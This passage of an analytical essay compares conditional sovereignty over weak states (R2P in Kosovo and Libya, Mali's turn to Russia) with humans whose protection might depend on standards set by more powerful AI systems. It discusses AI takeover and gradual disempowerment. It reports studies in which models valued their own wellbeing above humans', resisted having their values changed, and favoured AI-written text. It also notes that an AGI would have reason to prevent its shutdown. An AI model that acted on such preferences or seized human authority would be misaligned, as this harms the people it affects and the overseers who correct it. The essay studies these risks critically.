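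In Kosovo, Albanians had followed a policy of non-violence for most of the 1990s, although they were treated much worse than Bosnia's Muslims had been before the war. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began a full-scale rebellion in 1998 after obtaining weapons from Albania. Its political leader, Hashim Thaçi, admitted knowing that attacks on Serb forces would endanger "a great number of lives" among Albanian civilians. One of its founders said that the attacks had no military value and were meant to make the enemy "become more vicious". Some diplomats encouraged the rebels further. According to an Albanian negotiator, one of them said that Kosovo would not get a permanent foreign presence until 5,000 people had died.

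The evidence from Kosovo is strong because several rebels described the strategy themselves, and one newspaper had reported a version of it in 1993. Kuperman's case about Bosnia is weaker. Bosnia's leaders took a terrible risk, but they mostly tried to avoid provoking violence before recognition. Some opposed the cantons because they feared that Serbia and Croatia would use them to partition the country. Kuperman also interviewed the Bosnian leaders seven or eight years later, when they knew how the war had gone. Serb leaders chose to expel and kill civilians, however reckless the Bosnian leaders' decision was.

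Both wars began before R2P existed, so they are evidence only of how rebels responded to particular threats, precedents and promises of recognition. Even explicit American threats against Serbia in 1992 and 1993 did not set off a rebellion in Kosovo until the KLA had enough weapons.

Bellamy and Williams (2012) challenge the extension of this argument to R2P in *On the limits of moral hazard*, which discusses Darfur among other conflicts. One good reason to doubt the extension is that R2P offers rebels very poor insurance. The 2005 text commits the Security Council only to considering each case, and the Council has rarely approved force against a government. Most R2P measures, such as mediation and early warning, do little to help rebels win.

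In *Did the R2P Foster Violence in Libya?*, Kuperman (2019) improved on his earlier method by separating the decision to start a rebellion from the decision to continue it. Libya's uprising began on 15 February 2011, and within five days rebels had captured the main army garrison in the east. No government had yet offered them military help. Protesters had just brought down the rulers of neighbouring Tunisia and Egypt, and their example probably explains the outbreak better than hope of rescue does. Hope of rescue is a more plausible reason for fighting on in March, when Qaddafi's forces were winning, because by then British and French leaders were calling for a no-fly zone and France had recognised the rebels' council.

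The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, a summary of Kuperman's research, estimates that NATO's intervention made the war about six times as long. The estimate assumes Qaddafi would have retaken Benghazi quickly and without a massacre. Kuperman bases this on his belief that Qaddafi's forces did not target civilians, but a UN commission of inquiry found in 2012 that they had committed crimes against humanity.

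Rebellions did not become rarer after Libya, when the prospect of rescue faded. Syrian rebels fought for more than a decade without a Western air campaign against the government, and researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 armed conflicts involving a state in 2024, more than in any year since 1946. This is a rough test, and it cannot rule out moral hazard because many other things changed over the period, including the spread of jihadist groups. But it suggests that hope of humanitarian intervention is a minor cause of war in general, even though it was a major one in Kosovo.

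Kuperman's main proposal, in *Why R2P Backfires and How to Fix It*, is that outsiders should not intervene in ways that help rebels unless the government has targeted civilians. This would protect governments that fight rebels with restraint. But the Kosovo Liberation Army's strategy was to make the government attack civilians, and under this rule a successful provocation would still bring intervention.

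### Self-protection: weapons and patrons

Libya's government had met an important foreign demand before it fell. In 2003 Qaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme and agreed to pay compensation for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie. He also released many political prisoners over the next few years, and Kuperman notes that Amnesty International's 2010 report cited no major abuses after 1999. In return, the United States and Britain restored normal relations, but they never promised to protect him from a rebellion, and in 2011 they helped to overthrow him.

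North Korea has publicly cited Libya as a warning against disarming. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, its foreign ministry said that the West had used promises of security to coax Libya into disarming and had then attacked it. In January 2016, after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, state media said that the governments of Iraq and Libya had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes. In 2018 John Bolton, the American national security adviser, suggested Libya's disarmament as a model for North Korea. Vice-President Mike Pence then warned that North Korea might end like Libya if it made no deal. North Korean officials reacted so angrily that President Donald Trump briefly cancelled his summit with Kim Jong Un.

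These statements cannot explain why North Korea wanted nuclear weapons. It had been working on them for decades and tested them in 2006 and 2009, before Qaddafi was overthrown in 2011. A government under sanctions also has an obvious reason to claim that disarmament leads to invasion, whether or not its leaders believe it. North Korea also continued to negotiate after Qaddafi's fall. It agreed in February 2012 to suspend nuclear tests, though the deal soon collapsed, and Kim met Trump in 2018.

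The intervention in Libya probably made any later agreement harder to reach by weakening American assurances. A promise not to attack over weapons is less reassuring if the same government may intervene over human rights. It is less clear that keeping his nuclear programme would have saved Qaddafi. Libya was still far from having a bomb in 2003, as a senior North Korean diplomat pointed out in 2018, and might not have had one by 2011. NATO intervened because of how Qaddafi responded to an uprising, not because he had disarmed, although a nuclear weapon would very likely have made its members more cautious.

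Many weak governments that cannot build nuclear weapons can still find a patron. In Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's model, conditions have less influence when another power offers comparable rewards and demands less in return. In the Western Balkans, neither China nor Russia came close to replacing the EU, which accounted for almost 75 per cent of the region's trade.

Mali's soldiers seized power in 2020 and again in 2021. Russia gave them a better alternative to meeting outside conditions, and they brought in Russian mercenaries at the end of 2021. In January 2022 the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, imposed sanctions because the junta planned to delay elections for up to five years. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in July, after the junta promised elections by early 2024. The junta never held them, and Mali left the bloc in January 2025 with Burkina Faso and Niger.

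Russia also protected Mali from scrutiny. In August 2023 it vetoed the renewal of UN sanctions on Mali and of the expert panel that monitored them. The panel had reported on abuses by Malian troops and their foreign partners. In March 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, which had been supplying Russia with ammunition for the war in Ukraine.

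A patron can stop a Security Council decision more easily than it can make a country safe. Mali's junta turned to Russia, but by late 2025 jihadists were blocking fuel supplies to the capital. Conditions on democracy were only part of the reason Mali changed sides. The junta's other motives included frustration with a French military mission that had failed to defeat the jihadists.

### When conditions improved conduct

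Conditions worked best when a government wanted something only the judge could provide, expected to receive it soon after complying, and could comply without losing power. Croatia and Serbia met politically painful demands in these circumstances. When complying threatened a government's hold on office, as in Hungary, the EU achieved much less, even with large sums of money.

Conditions mainly changed appearances when donors judged governments by their laws and documents while the people in power still profited from the old practices. If a government had another source of support, such as Russia for Mali or oil revenue for Chad, conditions were more likely to lead it to switch alliances, or to fail outright. Conditions therefore tend to work least well on the worst governments, because they have the most to lose by changing how they rule.

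## Humans judged by AI systems

AI systems could one day impose similar conditions on humans. If they came to hold most of the world's wealth and means of force, they might let humans keep their property, govern themselves and live in safety only if humans met standards the systems had set. Several economists, philosophers and lawyers have written about how humans might live alongside more powerful minds, but not about conditional sovereignty. The comparison with weak states is an inference from their work and from the history of those states.

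### Protection through shared law and trade

In *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compared sharing a world with robots to choosing a country to live in. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a place with cheap goods, demand for their skills, and laws that limited theft and violence. They would care much less about how the inhabitants answered a survey of values. Once robots were far more capable than people, humans would be like retirees who had little labour to offer but owned property that the robots respected. Hanson expects this arrangement to work if the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

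In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson addressed the worry that the robots would take the property. He argued that many groups could already seize power if they coordinated, but rarely do. His example was that if short people killed all the tall people tonight, blond people might be next. He accepted that violence is more common between groups that live apart.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Such a law could keep powerless humans safe if enough powerful AIs upheld it. An AI that tried to organise a robbery would risk punishment before it had won over a majority, and any AI that joined would have to fear being in the next group of victims. This protection could fail if there were an obvious line where the law stopped applying, because robbing one clearly separate group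 can look like a special case. The post therefore warns against having different laws for humans and AIs. A performance test that only humans had to pass would create such a line.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein begin with the present, when humans hold the power. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. Under current law, such a system would be the property of the company that made it. If its goals differed from the company's, the company would have reason to switch it off or reprogram it, and the system would have reason to prevent that. Each side would do best by disabling the other, though both would be better off if neither did.

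An example with invented numbers shows how trade could change this. Suppose peace is worth 50 to each side. If one side attacks alone, it gets 70 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 20. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade raises the value of peace to each side by 30, peace is worth 80, more than the 70 from attacking alone, so a side that trusts the other to keep the peace has no reason to attack. A side that expected an attack would still attack, because 20 is better than nothing.

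To make this trade possible, Salib and Goldstein would let AGIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. They don't think a right not to be shut down would bring peace by itself, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and because it would benefit one side only at the other's expense.

The same objection applies if AIs are the stronger side. A promise not to harm humans who met a certain standard would protect them only while the AIs still wanted to keep it. Trade would give the AIs a reason to keep it, as long as humans had something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that to be true for longer than many people think. Even if AIs were better at every task, they might gain by concentrating on the most valuable work and paying humans to do some of the rest.

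Guive Assadi's version does not depend on AIs wanting human labour. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he said humans could be "pure rentiers", living off what they own. He argues that AIs that own property would leave human property alone, because seizing it would make every owner feel less secure. In *The case for AI property rights*, he uses Alaska as an example. The other 49 American states could overpower Alaska and take its roughly $1 trillion of wealth, but doing so would destroy trust in property everywhere.

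Assadi names three situations in which this protection would fail. A single AI might become so powerful that it needed nobody else. AIs might coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Or they might settle on a rule that only AIs can own property. He estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance of the rapid self-improvement that could produce a single dominant AI.

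One of Assadi's historical cases comes close to conditional protection. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to give up hunting for modern farming, so that they would need less land. Assadi writes that this policy worked well for the Cherokees, but Andrew Jackson's administration later took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Other tribes then found it harder to take American offers seriously, which made later wars worse. Assadi uses the case to argue that expropriation harms even the strong. But that harm did not stop Jackson from taking the Cherokees' land, even though they had met the stronger party's standard.

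### Losing influence and deferring to stronger minds

Humans could also lose their protection without any AI deciding to take it away. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, the paper argues, this need weakens, and so does people's influence as voters and consumers. This could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in technology. Englebert made a similar argument about African rulers who could neglect their citizens because recognition and aid came from abroad.

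Conditions on humans could then arise through many small decisions that each seemed reasonable. A bank might let an AI system decide who gets a mortgage, and a government might let one decide which towns can manage their own budgets. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. That is a fair criticism of confident predictions, but an interruption would only delay humans' loss of influence unless people used the time to keep institutions dependent on them.

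In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) is much more willing to let more powerful minds set the standard. His term "cosmic host" refers to whatever beings have the most influence over the cosmos, such as advanced alien civilisations, the creators of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks a host probably exists and may have norms. We would have prudential reasons to follow those norms, since the host might be able to help or harm us. We could also have moral reasons, like those of a guest who follows the house rules or an immigrant who obeys laws they had no part in making. If there are objective moral truths, the host probably understands them better than we do.

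Bostrom applies this mainly to the kind of superintelligence humans should build. He thinks it should be cooperative and modest. He also considers how much say each civilisation should have in the norms. Each person or each civilisation might get a vote, or more powerful civilisations might get more votes. He says we should not insist on the scheme we find fairest if the cosmic order has a different one.

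*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply to Bostrom, objects that the idea depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced minds want and whether they would come to think alike. Applying Bostrom's reasoning to AI systems that humans have built raises another problem. A guest has usually chosen to visit and can go home, but humans would be living under the AIs' rules in their own home. Greater knowledge would make an AI a better judge of what is right, but would not make it do what is right. Bostrom himself notes that a superintelligence might need moral motives to follow norms that did not serve its interests.

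### A city that fails the test

The five questions about conditional protection can be applied to human property, self-government and safety. The answers in the table are hypothetical.

| What is at risk | Possible standard | Who judges | What follows from failure | How standing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Productive use of land and energy | AI systems that want the same resources | Forced sale or seizure | Humans buy it back, if they can afford to |
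| Self-government | Competent administration | AI systems that run neighbouring communities | Rule by AI administrators | Humans pass the test, after years without practice |
| Safety | No serious harm to others | AI systems, possibly including those harmed | Confinement or force | Release after review, but nothing can restore the dead |

Imagine a human-run city of 100,000 people that manages its own hospitals, water supply and roads. Thirty residents die each year from failures that better administration would have prevented. AI systems run the neighbouring cities, which are the same size, and two people a year die this way in each. The AI systems allow any city up to twice their own figure, so the limit is four deaths a year. The human city is the best that humans have ever run, but it exceeds the limit and loses control of its services.

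Suppose instead that the city gets ten years to improve and halves its preventable deaths from thirty to fifteen. By then the AI-run cities have cut theirs to one, so the limit has fallen to two. The human city still has seven and a half times the permitted number of deaths, the same ratio as at the start.

Every city faces the same test, which is one of the safeguards that would help weak states. It gives the human city little protection, because a common test restrains a judge only if the judge might fail it too, and the AI systems pass so easily that a stricter limit would not affect them.

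But AI administration would save about 28 lives in the city in the first year, and anyone who defends self-government has to explain why it is worth those deaths. The city's best answer would be to hire AI systems to run its services while keeping the power to dismiss them, which would save most of the same lives. If the judges cared only about preventable deaths, they should accept this.

After twenty years of this arrangement, however, perhaps nobody in the city would know how to run a water supply, so its power to dismiss the AI systems would be of little use. The city could keep some of that power by training human engineers and using more than one AI contractor. A fixed standard, such as the death rate of the best human-run cities before AI, would also help, because the city could meet it and know it was safe.

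### The victims an AI judge could cite

Under R2P, the need to protect victims justifies an intervention. Without victims, the intervention would just be conquest, so AI systems that used this reasoning to take power from humans would need a victim to protect.

The case is most straightforward when the victims are other humans. An AI system that stopped a genocide would be doing what the Security Council is supposed to do under R2P, and the victims would probably welcome it. But this would justify acting only against the killers and those who commanded them, not taking self-government away from people elsewhere.

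An AI judge would have a much broader case against humans if it counted their treatment of animals. Humans kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, and some philosophers already consider this a grave wrong. The 2005 text covers only human populations, so an AI judge would be extending the doctrine, and almost every human society would fail the extended test. Humans might reply that animals matter less because they are less intelligent, but that argument would be dangerous because a judge far more intelligent than any human could use it to conclude that humans matter less too.

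AI systems might also cite how humans treat them. Companies can switch off or retrain the systems they own, and nobody knows whether this wrongs them. Salib and Goldstein avoid the question by basing their case for AI rights on human safety. If AI systems claimed to be the victims, they would be judging their own case, as Italy did when it cited Ethiopian raids to justify its invasion. The complaint could still be partly true. Assadi warns that denying AIs any rights could unite them against humans, and points to slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people. If AIs could take their complaints to court while humans still ran the courts, they would have less reason to enforce their claims themselves.

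Whoever the victims are, humanity as a whole is the wrong party to judge. R2P distinguishes a government from its population so that outsiders can act against the government to protect the people. A judgement against humans in general would make no such distinction, so it would fall on infants, people who had opposed the wrong, and the human victims the judge claimed to be protecting.

### How current models value people and their work

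Current models offer some evidence about the standards AI judges might apply. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. The model had to answer A or B, and they swapped the order to cancel out any habit of picking the first option.

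From these choices they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. Every outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.7, for example, the model chooses the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern more closely. The largest ones preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* less than 1 per cent of the time.

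The researchers then calculated how many lives in one country a model valued as much as one life in another, assuming that the utility of *N* lives follows the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some humans. It might deny these preferences if asked directly.

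These exchange rates are less precise than they look. If *a* is the same for both countries, the rate equals *e* to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. A difference of 0.5 gives a rate of about 1.6 when *a* is 1, but about 12 when *a* is 0.2. So if a model's answers depend little on the number of people involved, a slight preference between countries can produce an alarming rate. The answers are also stated preferences about imaginary events, and much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4o. The study is better evidence that models can acquire values nobody intended than of how a future AI would treat Americans.

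It also found that larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring if they are to judge people, though a few capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed later. Different models' values became more alike as the models grew, probably because developers train them on much of the same text. A person who appealed from one AI judge to another might therefore get the same answer for the same reasons.

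Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, studied a choice closer to everyday life. They had five language models write alternatives to human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models then saw each pair of descriptions in both orders and chose which item to recommend. Thirteen human research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the AI-written description.

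| Item | GPT-4 text, chosen by models | GPT-4 text, chosen by humans | GPT-3.5 text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5 text, chosen by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap was very large for products and much smaller for films. Some models also tended to pick whichever text came first, which can hide a preference. If a model picks the first text 80 per cent of the time, and picks the AI-written text in 90 per cent of its remaining choices, it will pick AI text only 58 per cent of the time overall.

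Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, pointed out that nobody told the models who had written each text, so they may have been responding to style rather than to the author's identity. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accepted this possibility but said the harm to human writers would be the same. The human sample is important because they define the bias as the gap between the models' choices and human choices. They agreed that it should be larger and more diverse, since only six people judged each type of item.

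*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the original choices to test whether models favoured their own writing over other models' writing. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance; the analysis could reliably have detected a difference of about 3.4 points. The main result held up, but the reanalysis used the same models from 2023 and 2024, so it does not show whether newer ones behave the same way.

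A preference for AI writing that models share is in one way worse for humans than each model favouring its own text, because a job applicant rejected by one company's model for sounding too human could not expect fairer treatment from another's. The applicant also could not find this standard in any published list of requirements, and the models' developers may not know about it either. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", under which people would have to pay for AI writing help just to be considered.

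### Where humans differ from weak states

Humans currently set the conditions that AI systems have to meet. Anthropic has written a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code for its own models that requires them to accept shutdown and ranks human control above finishing a task. Weak states never had a similar chance to shape the character of the powers that would judge them. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, training a model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias. Such influence may not last, because a rule written while humans are stronger will bind AI systems later only if the systems still accept it or depend on others who enforce it.

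States that ran neotrusteeships usually wanted to leave, because governing was costly and their leaders answered to voters at home. AI administrators might find a human city very cheap to run and would have no voters of their own, so they would have less reason to leave.

Weak states could also look for another patron, as Mali did. Humans could do the same only if AI systems remained divided and some of them gained from taking the human side. This is one reason Assadi and the reply to Hanson favour a world with many different AIs, closely mixed with human organisations.

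The most important difference is the purpose of the protection. A government holds power on behalf of its people, so it makes sense to ask whether it uses that power well. A person's right to life has no such purpose, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives it to everyone, however useful or competent they are. Courts do imprison people for crimes, but they judge each person separately, and prisoners keep the right not to be tortured or killed at will.

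The reasoning behind conditional sovereignty applies more to some human protections than others. It applies most easily to self-government, because a city council, like a national government, has authority over people it can harm. It applies in part to property, which human law already taxes and sometimes takes for public use in return for compensation. It hardly applies to a person's basic safety. AI systems could restrain someone who was attacking others, but they could not use this reasoning to justify killing people who performed badly.

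### The case for accepting some conditions

Unconditional protection for human self-government would shield tyrants, just as unconditional sovereignty does. A dictator with obedient AI police could be harder to overthrow than any past ruler, and his subjects' only hope might be AI systems outside his control. Those subjects would have good reason to want his authority to depend on how he treated them.

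A published condition could also leave humans better off than they would be without one. If AI systems were far stronger than humans, they could harm humans with or without a doctrine. A stated standard would give humans something to cite, as League membership did for Ethiopia, and would let other AI systems see when one of them had broken it.

This second argument is strongest if AI systems already have unchecked power. It is much weaker while humans can still influence how those systems develop, because accepting a performance test now would help establish the dividing line between humans and AIs that *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns about. A safer rule would protect every person's life and basic property without a test, and put conditions only on power over others. It would apply to AI administrators as well as human governments, so an AI that ruled a city badly could also lose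 its authority.
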